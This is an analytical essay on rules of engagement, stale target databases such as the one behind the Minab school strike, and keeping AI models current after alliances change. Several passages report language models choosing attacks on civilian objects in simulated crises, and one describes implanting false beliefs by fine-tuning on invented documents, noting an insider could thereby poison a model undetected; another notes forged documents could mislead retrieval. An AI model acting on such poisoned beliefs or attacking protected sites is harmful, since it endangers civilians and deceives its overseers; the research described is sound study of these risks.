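In the late 2000s, Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, used US Army funding to develop the best-known design for a machine that applies such rules. His "ethical governor" was a separate program between a robot's decision software and its weapon. It checked each proposed attack against constraints from the law of war and the rules of engagement. The robot could fire only if no constraint forbade the attack and at least one required it. In one simulation, a drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery, and the governor blocked the attack because of the location. With no order loaded, the governor blocked every attack, which is a safe default for a drone looking for targets but not for a ship under attack.

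*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey, distinguishes rules, which typically list what a machine may do in a given context, from constraints, which list what must not happen. It also describes model checking, a mathematical way to verify that a system has a given property. Researchers have applied this method to the ethical decisions of an autonomous aircraft. It could prove that the battery's software never permits fire without approval, but not that an aircraft labelled hostile is actually hostile.

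DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, aims to develop benchmarks through its *ASIMOV* programme for how ethically difficult a task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it. In its call for proposals, DARPA asked researchers to break ethical values into parts that they could test and score. An "ethical autonomy language" is meant to help testers describe difficult situations, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing*.

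DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts, each for a different approach. Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, describes a 24-month programme, so the first contracts, from October 2024, should have finished by now. DARPA's public descriptions cover the programme's aims and contractors but include no test results for judging whether the scores predict behaviour in the field.

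*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes a design closer to Arkin's. A legal officer reviews the rules of engagement, the commander's intent and the mission plan, and the system then executes them as clauses. A register lists each system and the current state of its model. For some kinds of engagement, several designated officers must each approve through separate controls, so one compromised component cannot authorise force. The paper leaves lethal autonomous weapons to later work.

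Requiring multiple approvals suits a planned strike better than a ship's defence. If each of three officers independently answers in time on 95 per cent of occasions, all three will do so on about 86 per cent (0.95^3), so the system would block roughly one justified shot in seven.

Language models could interpret the rules directly, but the test results so far are a reason not to let them decide alone. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested 21 models on questions based on the law of war, the rules of engagement and Pentagon ethics regulations, and found wide variation and systematic failures.

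*WARBENCH* (2026) tested models on 136 military scenarios. Legal compliance ranged from 31 per cent for Llama-3.2-3B, a small model suited to portable devices, to 92 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Disproportionate force accounted for 38 per cent of violations, and attacks on protected sites accounted for 27 per cent. A model's refusal rate was a poor guide to its compliance, as Opus 4.6 had the highest compliance but refused only 8.1 per cent of requests.

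*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 as commanders in 90 simulated crises. All three models attacked civilian objects, with violation rates from 16.7 to 66.7 per cent. Developers have since released much stronger models, which may well do better.

These studies asked models to answer questions or choose actions. Turning an order into conditions is safer because people can check the result before anyone relies on it. A model could draft the five conditions from a written order and look for clauses that contradict one another. A legal officer would then approve the draft, and a simple fixed program would apply it.

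### How much of the rules can be encoded

Supporters of encoding argue that a fixed rule produces the same result at the end of a long watch as at the start, and that investigators can run it again after an accident. Lawyers could review all 48 combinations of the battery's rule in an afternoon, but nobody can list in advance how a tired crew will read a paragraph. The Vincennes case supports this argument because the ship's computers had the correct altitude, but Navy medical experts thought stress had led the crew to fit the evidence to the attack they expected.

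Critics reply that sensor data cannot settle the hardest legal questions. Proportionality forbids an attack if expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The test for necessity is whether force is needed at all. Both depend on what the commander is trying to achieve and what else could achieve it.

In the same incident, the captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides judged that Flight 655 was no threat, partly because of its course and what earlier flights had done. Two of his crew recalled identifying it as a regular airliner. An encoded rule could have used that knowledge only if somebody had thought to include it.

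Sari (2026) argues in *Target Selection by AWS* that approving a general rule in advance cannot fulfil the legal duty to verify a target, because that duty applies to each particular target. On Sari's account, the duty includes gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding the target's legal status and singling out the actual person or object.

*Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) raises a broader objection. It describes a dilemma in which one choice is morally better, but finding that choice would require solving the halting problem, which means deciding whether any given program will ever stop. No computer can do this for every program. The proof rules out a machine that always makes the right moral choice, but it does not apply to a rule that checks five facts and stops.

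Limits of place, time and authority are therefore the strongest candidates for encoding, because a machine can check them exactly and block an attack that breaks them. The machine can look up friend and foe designations in dated tables. Hostile conduct is harder to encode, so its definition should be narrow for firing and broad for issuing warnings or launching decoys. People should judge proportionality, using software estimates of who is nearby.

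This division becomes difficult when time is very short. Stark's crew had five minutes between the radar lock and the first launch, which was enough for a person to order a warning. Once the first missile was in the air, they had about two minutes. Automatic fire is easiest to justify when the targets are missiles, since shooting one down over open sea endangers few bystanders. But it still depends on the criteria for recognising a missile, and in 2003 a British Tornado aircraft met the criteria used by a Patriot system.

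## Keeping target databases, no-strike lists and watchlists current

When the target is a building, how the rules of engagement apply depends on a database record of what stands at its coordinates. Analysts may have written that record years before the war, and the people inside the building cannot correct it, because they don't know it exists. Lists of people and groups go out of date too.

### How a place becomes a target

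In the United States, a site first enters a general intelligence database as an installation, such as a port, barracks or factory. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, maintains this database and gives each entry an identification number, a category and coordinates. At this stage the entry only describes the site, and nobody has decided to attack it. Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike* cites a former senior defence official, who said that specialised analysts designate a building as a possible target years in advance, with layers of oversight. After that, the building might not be reviewed again until a commander considers a strike.

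Staff at a regional command then develop the target by choosing where a weapon should hit and estimating the harm to civilians nearby. After that, vetting tests whether the intelligence is accurate, for example whether a building is still a naval headquarters, and validation tests whether an attack would be lawful and serve the commander's aims. A stale entry can easily pass validation, since a lawyer who reads "naval headquarters" has no reason to object. Vetting should catch it, but The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, describes vetting as optional under US doctrine.

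Approved targets go onto the command's target list, and planners choose each day's strikes from it. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes another check in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike, when human reviewers confirm that each target is legitimate and send anything odd for further analysis with computer-vision software.

A no-strike list is a separate file of places that forces must not attack, such as hospitals, schools, embassies and places of worship. Staff compile it from intelligence, maps and coordinates that aid organisations send, and check each proposed target against it. They also need a way to suspend an entry, because a building can lose its protection if an enemy fights from it. Michigan Public (2026) reported that the Pentagon's civilian harm teams helped draw up these lists, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the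 teams by 90 per cent. TribLive reported that Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian protection centre from 2024, told the Associated Press that people there knew the no-strike list was out of date.

A no-strike list can catch an outdated target entry only if staff compile the two lists from different sources. If they fill both from one old database, a school that the database records as a barracks will be on the target list and missing from the no-strike list.

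### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, during lessons. The legal journal Just Security describes three impacts. After the first, the principal reportedly moved pupils to an interior prayer room and called their parents to collect them, and the second missile then hit that room. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) reports two missiles, and in July The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) still listed the number as unknown.

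The death tolls also differ. Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that Minab's prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils and 26 teachers, while independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children. Iranian state media gave a toll of 168 children and 14 adults, according to Cohen's CNN article *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*. A letter from 25 senators, published by the U.S. Senate (2026), cited reports of at least 175 dead, about 120 of them children. A total of 156 or 157 seems the best supported, because the prosecutor's count and the independent one are so close. Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* describes the group's public record of victims' names and ages, which outsiders can check more easily than a total.

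The school building had once been part of an Iranian naval compound. Satellite images reviewed by the Washington Post showed that walls separated it from the base by 2015, according to Newser. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* reported that the school had its own website, and it was also on Google Maps.

In 2019 a US analyst noticed that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school. The analyst recorded this in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official database commands use to develop targets. Staff reviewed the site several more times in later years without updating that database. Senator Tim Kaine complained in a letter to Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a military target (Kaine, 2026). Because people kept reviewing and renewing the Minab entry, it would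 have seemed better supported than it was.

The official database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in changes. The DIA is replacing it with a more automated system, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), but the move is years behind schedule. GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. The Decoder reports that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one, and that target data used in Syria in the mid-2010s was sometimes 10 or 20 years old. Finishing MARS would not have been enough to save the school, because somebody would also have had to connect it to the tool that held the analyst's note.

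Officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM) had the last chance to catch the error when they prepared the strike, but they built the coordinates from outdated DIA data, according to preliminary findings in a New York Times report carried by Oman Observer, *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says* (2026). The imagery was seven years old. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's targeting software did display alerts to re-verify old intelligence. Cohen's sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war.

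Some accounts describe other errors. According to Newser, people familiar with the operation said the building was categorised as a factory and that planners may have confused it with a nearby arms depot. A UN fact-finding mission found that the United States had relied on inadequately verified intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site (AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026). A recent photograph of the playground should have raised doubts in either case.

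### What officials have confirmed

Most of this account comes from anonymous officials. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of CENTCOM, said publicly in May that the Pentagon's investigation had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to Shalev. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) reported that he also described the investigation as "coming to an end". President Trump first blamed Iran. In June he said "Nobody did that on purpose", but later that month he told reporters he had seen nothing to make him believe that the United States had carried out the attack.

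An officer from outside CENTCOM submitted a report to the command in April. After a noteworthy strike, DIA analysts would normally also review all the relevant imagery and intelligence for a final damage review, but nobody had ordered one by early July. Cohen's sources saw this as damage control. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace the review and had taken longer because the failures went back years. Even if the official is right, the delay had a practical effect: one source said the information could have helped commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran, but CENTCOM had let only a handful of officers see it.

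The Pentagon had still not published its report in mid-October. Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold it until at least after the 3 November midterm elections, according to Crust News. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) also reported the delay. Bloomberg said the report blames flawed intelligence, out-of-date imagery and too much reliance on AI.

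The UN mission published its findings in September and concluded that the United States had aimed at the school building itself, rather than hitting it by accident while attacking the base next door. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, quotes the report's finding that the United States acted "with the requisite mental element of recklessness", and the mission called the strike a war crime. These findings are compatible with a database error, because the planners could have aimed at the school believing it was part of the base. The legal dispute is over how blameworthy it was not to check. Human Rights Watch argued that the findings "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". The State Department did not consider the UN report credible, and Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the mission could have made a more convincing case.

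### The reported role of AI

CENTCOM used Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine satellite images, radar signals and communications on one display. The system also proposed which unit should strike each target and with what weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Maven and Anthropic's language model Claude, which worked inside it, together suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war.

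No public evidence shows that an AI model first picked the school. Semafor's sources blamed people, and the former military leaders it interviewed thought the compound had probably been on a target list the United States had compiled over decades. Bloomberg's September investigation found that AI played a less direct role. As Khaama Press' *تحقیقات پنتاگون درباره حمله به مکتب میناب ایران* (2026) summarises it, staff relied too heavily on Maven and wrongly expected it to identify old data. They were also under pressure to carry out more than 1,000 strikes in 24 hours, and Hegseth had cut the teams that might have checked for civilians.

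These accounts are compatible. A person could have written the bad entry, and others could have skipped the check because they thought the software had done it. If so, the fault lay partly in how the Pentagon had described Maven to its users. Staff needed to know whether Maven compared the date of each entry with newer images, and what it did when no newer images were available.

### Belgrade in 1999 and Kunduz in 2015

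The same kind of error had already killed three Chinese journalists in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, when a US bomber hit the Chinese embassy during NATO's air war against Yugoslavia. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency about 300 metres away. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told Congress that July that an officer had tried to locate the headquarters from its street address by comparing house numbers on parallel streets, which led the officer to the wrong building.

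The no-strike check should have caught the mistake, but the databases still listed the Chinese embassy at the address it had left in 1996. American diplomats had visited the new building, but nobody had entered its location in the databases that targeting staff used. Several headquarters reviewed the target against the same outdated data, so their reviews made staff more confident without giving them any new information. One intelligence officer doubted the location and telephoned colleagues before the strike, but nobody stopped the attack. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

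On 3 October 2015 a US AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), and killed 42 people. The hospital was correctly entered on the no-strike list, and MSF had given its coordinates to US and Afghan authorities, most recently a few days earlier. The US military's inquiry found that the gunship had taken off in a hurry without the list or a full briefing. A communications fault then kept the crew from receiving information in flight.

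The crew were looking for a different building, which the Taliban had seized. Their targeting system first directed them to an open field, so they chose a large building nearby that seemed to match the description. About a minute before firing, they sent its coordinates to their headquarters, which had the no-strike list. Nobody there noticed that the coordinates matched the hospital's. MSF staff called during the attack to say it was hitting a hospital, but the firing continued.

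| Case | Who had the correct information | Where it was lost | Check most likely to have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese embassy, 1999 | Diplomats who had visited | Nobody entered the new address in the databases | Comparison with a source outside those databases, such as the embassy's published address |
| Kunduz hospital, 2015 | Headquarters, on its no-strike list | The list never reached the aircraft, and nobody compared the coordinates | Automatic comparison before firing |
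| Minab school, 2026 | The analyst who wrote the 2019 note, and anyone with a public map | The note never reached the official database, and commanders bypassed warnings | A block on old entries until somebody had examined a recent image |

A better database would have helped in Belgrade and Minab but not in Kunduz, where the correct entry was in the wrong place. In all three cases, someone on the American side already had the right information, so connecting the existing people and files would have helped more than collecting more intelligence.

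### What happens when a group comes off a terrorist list

Governments list groups and people as well as places. The removal of Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS) shows how slowly a decision can reach every copy of a list. HTS grew out of al-Nusra Front, al-Qaeda's Syrian branch, and its leader, Ahmed al-Sharaa, became Syria's president after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. On 8 July 2025 the US State Department took HTS off its list of foreign terrorist organisations.

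That changed one legal list. The United States also has a separate sanctions list of people and groups whose property banks must freeze, and revoking a designation on one list does not revoke it on the other. Other governments keep their own lists too:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 8 July 2025 | The United States removes HTS from its list of foreign terrorist organisations |
| 21 October 2025 | Britain removes HTS from its list of banned groups |
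| 6 November 2025 | The UN Security Council removes al-Sharaa from its sanctions list, but leaves the group's entry in place |
| 7 November 2025 | The United States removes al-Sharaa from its sanctions list |

The US government therefore delisted the group's leader 122 days after delisting the group. In September 2025 al-Sharaa addressed the UN General Assembly in New York while he was still on the UN sanctions list. These entries remained because each list had a separate legal basis and needed a separate decision, not because someone had forgotten to update them. A bank that blocked a payment to him that month could therefore have been following the law.

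Aliases make removals harder. The United States listed HTS in 2018 as an alias of al-Nusra Front, and Britain listed it in 2017 as an alias of al-Qaeda. Somebody searching for an entry headed "HTS" might find none and conclude that nothing needed changing. In Britain, deleting the whole entry would also have taken al-Qaeda off the list. Staff have to remove the right name from the right entry, then test that the other names still produce a match.

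After the legal change, private companies have to update their own copies of the list. A bank usually buys its screening data from a supplier, which downloads the government's file, merges it with lists from other countries and sends out an update. The bank's software then compares customers and payments with the new file. These steps can take a day or less, because governments publish the changes in machine-readable form. The bank's own additions take longer to correct. An employee may have put a Syrian charity on an internal blocklist in 2019 because of a suspected link to HTS, and updating the government's file will not remove it. Risk scores and old case notes can also keep the charity flagged.

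Watchlists of people are even harder to keep current. Agencies nominate individuals to the US government's central terrorist watchlist based on their own evidence, so delisting HTS does not remove a man whom an agency listed as a member. The agency has to review his record, and it may find that he belongs on the list for another reason, such as earlier work for al-Qaeda. Border officers also apply immigration law, which can treat a group as a terrorist organisation even when it is not on the State Department's list. By law, revoking a designation does not affect prosecutions for what people did while it was in force.

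The number of former HTS members whose records have been reviewed is not publicly known. These reviews became more urgent in November 2025, when Syria joined the US-led coalition against Islamic State. Many HTS fighters had by then joined the new Syrian army, so a US unit could be working with a man whom airport screening would still flag as a terrorist suspect. If staff could search watchlist entries by the reason for each listing, then on the day a group was delisted they could find everyone listed as, for example, a "member of HTS" and start with those listed for no other reason.

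### Expiry dates and forced revalidation

Suppose 1 per cent of the sites in a target database change use each year (an invented figure). After seven years without an update, the age of the imagery reportedly used for Minab, about 6.8 per cent of entries would be wrong (1 − 0.99^7), or 68 in a list of 1,000. If no entry were more than a year old, at most about ten would be wrong. The true rate surely differs between a missile silo and an office block beside a base, so an entry's expiry date should depend on the type of site. Entries for buildings in towns and anything on the edge of a military compound should expire soonest.

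A yearly check of a database with 50,000 entries would take about 67 analysts, if each review takes two hours and each analyst has 1,500 working hours a year for the task. But a force only needs a current check on the targets it is about to strike. For 1,000 targets, that takes 2,000 hours, or two weeks' work for 25 analysts. According to the senators' letter, the administration spent weeks planning the war. Most of the checking of preselected targets could therefore have happened before the first day, so the pressure of 1,000 strikes in a day is a weak excuse for failing to check them.

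Minab also shows that revalidation can fail even when it is carried out. Reviewers who open an entry marked "naval facility" and see an old image will probably approve it again. A useful review needs a newer image, and the reviewer should write down what it shows before seeing the stored label. Someone who has just written "walled yard with play equipment" is less likely to accept "naval facility". The record should list the date of the newest evidence separately from the date of the review, so that a review without new evidence does not reset the expiry date.

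No-strike entries need a different rule. Expiry should prompt a check but leave the protection in place until somebody has positive evidence that the site has closed. Otherwise, a late review would remove a hospital's protection. Leaving a person's watchlist entry in place can harm an innocent traveller, while deleting it can let an attacker through, so an overdue review should go to a more senior official with a deadline.

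### A way to object and a block that holds

The analyst in 2019 and the intelligence officer in 1999 both told somebody about a problem, but neither objection was attached to the target's record. Kaine asked Hegseth what formal procedures exist for reporting concerns and for reviewing a target afterwards. Such a procedure could use each installation's existing identification number. An analyst who writes "possible school" in any connected tool would enter that number, and the note would appear in the official record and on every target list that includes the site. The target would then go on hold until someone who had not approved it answered in writing.

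Such a channel could become a nuisance if anyone could freeze any target indefinitely. If nobody answers an objection within a time limit of, say, three days, it should go to a higher headquarters with the hold still in force. Counting how many objections turn out to be right would also show whether analysts are using the channel well and whether commanders are listening.

The software already had warnings before the Minab strike, but commanders could proceed despite them. A stronger design would block coordinates from being sent to a weapon if the target's record had expired, an objection was open, or the location was on or near a no-strike entry. To clear the block, someone would have to attach a recent image and sign for it. That person should not be the officer under pressure to produce targets, and the software should keep a permanent log.

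Commanders reasonably object that troops under fire can't wait for an analyst. An exception for immediate defence makes sense, but it should be narrow, because the gunship at Kunduz had also taken off in a hurry to support forces on the ground. A computer can compare a pair of coordinates with a no-strike list in well under a second, so the exception could waive the requirement for a new image but keep the comparison. It could also require a person to say aloud what the protected place is before overriding a match. Under that rule, about a minute before the gunship at Kunduz first fired, someone at headquarters would have had to say that the target was a hospital.

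### Comparing targets with public maps

Public maps can provide the independent source that was missing in Belgrade. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope software will compare target lists with services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person for review. Such software would have had a good chance of flagging the Minab school, which was on the map under its own name.

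The workload would be manageable. Suppose that five of 1,000 proposed targets are really schools or clinics. If the comparison detects 80 per cent of these and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others, it produces four correct warnings and about 50 false ones. At half an hour each, checking all 54 would take 27 hours of work, or three hours for a team of nine people. The comparison would still miss one protected site, so it cannot replace checking recent images.

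Public maps are also incomplete, especially in poor countries and war zones, and anyone can edit some of them. An enemy could mark a missile depot as a school. So a map entry should prompt a review but not decide its outcome, and a missing entry should count for very little. Planners would have to download the maps in bulk beforehand, since looking up sites one at a time on a public service could reveal the targets.

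### Whether more AI would help

Supporters of more AI can point out that all the information needed to protect the Minab school was in digital form, but people had failed to connect it for seven years. Software can read an analyst's note, a school's website and a new satellite image for every entry in a database, and repeat the check the next month. No military will employ enough analysts to do that. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the AI programme behind Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that he could barely find people for targeting work as early as 2017. The Pentagon has since announced a programme for AI agents, which The Decoder presents as a move in this direction.

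Critics reply that AI has so far made it easier to propose targets than to check them. At 1,000 targets in 24 hours, a new one comes up every 86 seconds. If 25 reviewers split them and worked the full 24 hours, each would have 36 minutes per target, and more proposals would leave them less time. Bloomberg's account suggests a second danger, that people check less when they believe a machine has already checked. A faster system using the same outdated database would then lead to more strikes on the wrong buildings each day. Shanahan, who does not oppose military AI, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

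The disagreement is partly about two different uses of AI. When a system proposes targets from the database, any stale entry can pass straight into its output. A system that looks for reasons to remove targets can reduce errors, provided that it has other evidence. If it uses only the official record, it will repeat the mistake of 1999, when one headquarters after another confirmed the embassy as a target from the same old data. A language model's memory is not a safe substitute for other evidence, because it stops at the model's knowledge cutoff.

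The evidence favours setting up checks before speeding up target selection. A command could test a checking system by planting known schools and hospitals among the military sites on old target lists and measuring how many it finds. It could then limit the number of targets proposed each day to what its reviewers can examine with the system's help. It would also need to tell reviewers how many of the planted schools and hospitals the system missed, so that they don't assume it has caught them all, as staff reportedly did with Maven.

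## Updating AI models and threat models that assume old alliances

An analyst can correct a target record by typing in the new facts, but a trained model consists of numerical parameters, with no entry to edit. Staff have to change its behaviour indirectly, then check that the plans and threat rankings that depend on it reflect the change.

### How an old alliance gets into a model

An image or signal classifier gets its friend and foe designations from the labels in its training data. Suppose labellers mark 10,000 pictures of the northern neighbour's fighter as "hostile". Training software adjusts the model's parameters until it gives that answer for most of the pictures. The model doesn't contain the pictures or the labels, so correcting the label file doesn't change its output until somebody retrains it.

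A language model learns by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. If thousands of articles describe the neighbour as an adversary and only a few report the treaty, the old relationship will probably influence the model more. Developers then usually fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller set of examples, which can teach a designation without stating it. If staff officers write 500 sample threat assessments that all rank the neighbour first, the fine-tuned model will probably still rank it first after the treaty.

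A single date describes a model's knowledge cutoff only roughly. *Benchmarking Open-Weight Foundation Models for Global AI Technical Governance* (2026) cites earlier research showing that training data contains too little about the last several months before the cutoff, so the data may barely mention a treaty signed then. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found that several models had more than one partial cutoff, possibly from different stages of training. When asked for their cutoff, models can give a date that is too early, and they can also invent events from long after the real cutoff. Staff should therefore test a model with questions about dated events instead of relying on the date it gives.

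### Three signs that a model is out of date

The plainest sign that a model is out of date is an old answer to a direct question. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (Hossain, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open models on 8,746 changes of office-holder between 2010 and 2024. The models gave the old name a higher probability than the new one in 53 to 54 per cent of cases. Often they had not learned the new name well enough to produce it. But even when they had, they still favoured the old name in 4 to 10 per cent of cases unless the question included a date. The rate of these conflicts was highest for heads of state, among the five kinds of office.

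Starting the question with a date, such as "As of 2024", recovered the new name in 61 to 81 per cent of the conflicts. This takes little effort, but it works only if the model saw the new fact in training. Hossain and colleagues also tried to detect the conflicts automatically and did little better than guessing, so it is safer to date every question than to rely on detection.

A model can also answer the direct question correctly and still plan as if nothing had changed. It might confirm that a country has left the alliance, then route tanker aircraft through that country's airspace. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) examined this kind of failure in GPT-2 Large, a small, older language model. Some components that mattered for multi-step questions were inactive when the model answered a direct one. A correction that works for the direct question may therefore leave those components unchanged.

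*Benchmarking LLMs for Political Science* (2025) found that GPT-4o simulated countries' votes at the United Nations less accurately when the votes came after its October 2023 cutoff. Its balanced accuracy, which gives each kind of vote equal weight, fell from 0.675 for earlier votes to 0.528 for later ones. Its accuracy at predicting whether a draft resolution would pass stayed high, so a team that tested only those predictions would have missed the decline.

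The third sign appears when a supplied document contradicts what the model learned. *Task Matters* (2025) found that every model it tested did worse when it had to answer against its learned knowledge, except on tasks that needed no knowledge. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that documents changed models' answers less often for facts that change regularly than for facts that never change. This is a problem for anyone using documents to update a model about an office-holder or an alliance, because those facts change.

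Models can also rely too heavily on a document. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites a test in which GPT-5.2 had to answer from what it learned in training. Its accuracy fell from 89.2 to 33.7 per cent when the prompt included plausible text that contradicted that training. An enemy might exploit this by slipping a forged treaty into the document store.

### What should change when a country leaves an alliance

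A good update changes some answers and leaves others alone. The table applies this to a country that has just left an alliance.

| Question | Should the answer change? |
|---|---|
| Is it a member? | Yes |
| Must the members defend it? | Yes, unless another treaty still requires it |
| May allied forces use its bases? | Perhaps, since a separate agreement may govern them |
| May allied aircraft cross its airspace? | Perhaps, since the permission may have its own expiry date |
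| Is it a threat? | Only if there is other evidence, because leaving does not make a country hostile |
| Which radar do its fighters carry? | No |

The "perhaps" rows need documents because nobody can deduce the answers from alliance membership. In 1966 France left NATO's integrated military command and told foreign forces to leave the country, but it remained in the alliance. A model that inferred basing rights from membership would have been wrong about France.

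Researchers score updates in a similar way, by asking the model about the changed fact, facts that follow from it, and facts that should stay the same. Most of the experiments below tested updates to office-holders, company headquarters or invented facts, so their scores are only a rough guide to how well a model would handle a change in alliances.

### Supplying current documents

The quickest remedy is retrieval, which updates the model's information without changing its parameters. Staff put current documents in the model's document store, and software adds the relevant passages to each question.

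In *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) compared a simple retrieval method with several methods that change a model's parameters. They applied a long series of changed facts to an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before answering. Retrieval beat every method that changed parameters. It raised the model's accuracy from 3 to 90 per cent on direct questions, but only from 4 to 45 per cent on questions about the consequences of the changed facts.

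Old documents in the store can undo much of the benefit. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, gave two models four numbered statements and told them that higher-numbered statements were newer. When the new fact came with three unrelated statements, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. Replacing one unrelated statement with the old version of the fact reduced accuracy to 44.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8 per cent for the newer and larger Qwen3-14B. In all 50 errors, the model gave the old answer although it had also been given the new one.

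The "new" facts in this test were false, such as the claim that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*. The old versions often matched what the models had learned, which may explain part of the effect. But a model is in much the same position when a treaty is signed after its training cutoff, because the old documents match its training data and only the new document conflicts with it.

When staff add the treaty to the store, they therefore also need to remove older assessments that it contradicts, or mark them as superseded so that the search leaves them out, and keep the originals in an archive. Retrieving more text does not replace this work. In the same study, Qwen2.5's accuracy on a wider set of questions fell from 45 to 32 per cent when the limit on retrieved text rose from 64 to 512 tokens (short pieces of text), even though the newest statement was always included.

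### Fine-tuning on the change

Fine-tuning suits equipment that cannot reach a document store, such as a computer aboard a drone. How well it works depends heavily on the training examples. Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, using the 32-billion-parameter model Qwen3-32B and 38 realistic changes, including new heads of state and chief executives.

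The method starts with a short invented news story about each change. The model then writes questions that require both the new fact and something it already knew, such as who leads the government of a particular poet's home country. One copy of the model, the teacher, answers with access to the story. A second copy, the student, usually has to answer without it, and training adjusts the student until its answers match the teacher's.

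When the student reasoned step by step, it correctly answered 94.4 per cent of questions that depended on a changed fact, compared with 83.5 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning on direct questions. On questions that combined two or three changes, step-by-step reasoning reached 99 per cent and ordinary fine-tuning only 37.5 per cent. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only 32 of these questions, but the gap is relevant because a war plan would usually combine several changed facts too.

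Implausible changes were harder. On a second set of questions, with edits such as making Swedish the official language of Japan, the best version of the method scored 83 per cent. In one example, the model produced the new fact in its reasoning, labelled it "fictional" and reverted to the old one. A sudden defection by a long-standing ally might seem just as implausible to a model trained on decades of text about the alliance, so the training examples should explain why the ally defected.

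Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how well a change to what a model treats as true holds up under pressure. They implanted 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, including that Indonesia had withdrawn its application to join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. To implant a fact by fine-tuning, they trained the model on 40,000 invented documents that treated it as true, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

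The researchers then gave the model practical tasks, asked it about indirect consequences and had a second model argue against the fact for four turns. Fine-tuning held up well, except on claims that contradicted basic science. Putting the fact in the prompt also affected the model's work on the tasks and its answers about consequences, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged. The result is weaker evidence for events after the cutoff, because the unmodified model already leaned towards many of the false versions.

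That durability becomes a problem if the country later rejoins the alliance, because the next update has to overcome tens of thousands of documents that treat its departure as settled. A prompt or a retrieved document is much easier to withdraw. The experiment also shows that somebody with access to the training process could make a model treat an enemy as a friend, and that ordinary questioning might not reveal the change.

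### Editing a stored fact directly

Direct editing is meant to change one fact in a model without retraining it on many examples. Software finds parameters that strongly influence the answer to a question such as "Who leads country X?", then calculates a small change to them that produces the new answer. Test results are discouraging, although the method seems ideal for correcting an alliance.

In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, a model edited with AlphaEdit, one of the stronger methods, correctly answered 96.5 per cent of direct questions but only 4.3 per cent of questions that depended on the change. When the model reasoned step by step before answering, even its score on direct questions fell to 17.5 per cent. Ren and colleagues saw a similar problem when an edited model's reasoning led it back to outdated knowledge.

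The table compares the remedies when the model reasons before it answers. The two experiments used different models and questions, so only rows from the same experiment can be compared directly.

| Remedy | Experiment | Direct questions | Questions that depend on the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Ren and colleagues | 90% | 45% |
| AlphaEdit | Ren and colleagues | 46% | 8% |
| AlphaEdit | Gao and colleagues | 17.5% | 3.6% |
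| Fine-tuning on direct questions | Gao and colleagues | 96.5% | 83.5% |
| Fine-tuning on stories and multi-step questions | Gao and colleagues | 98.2% | 94.4% |

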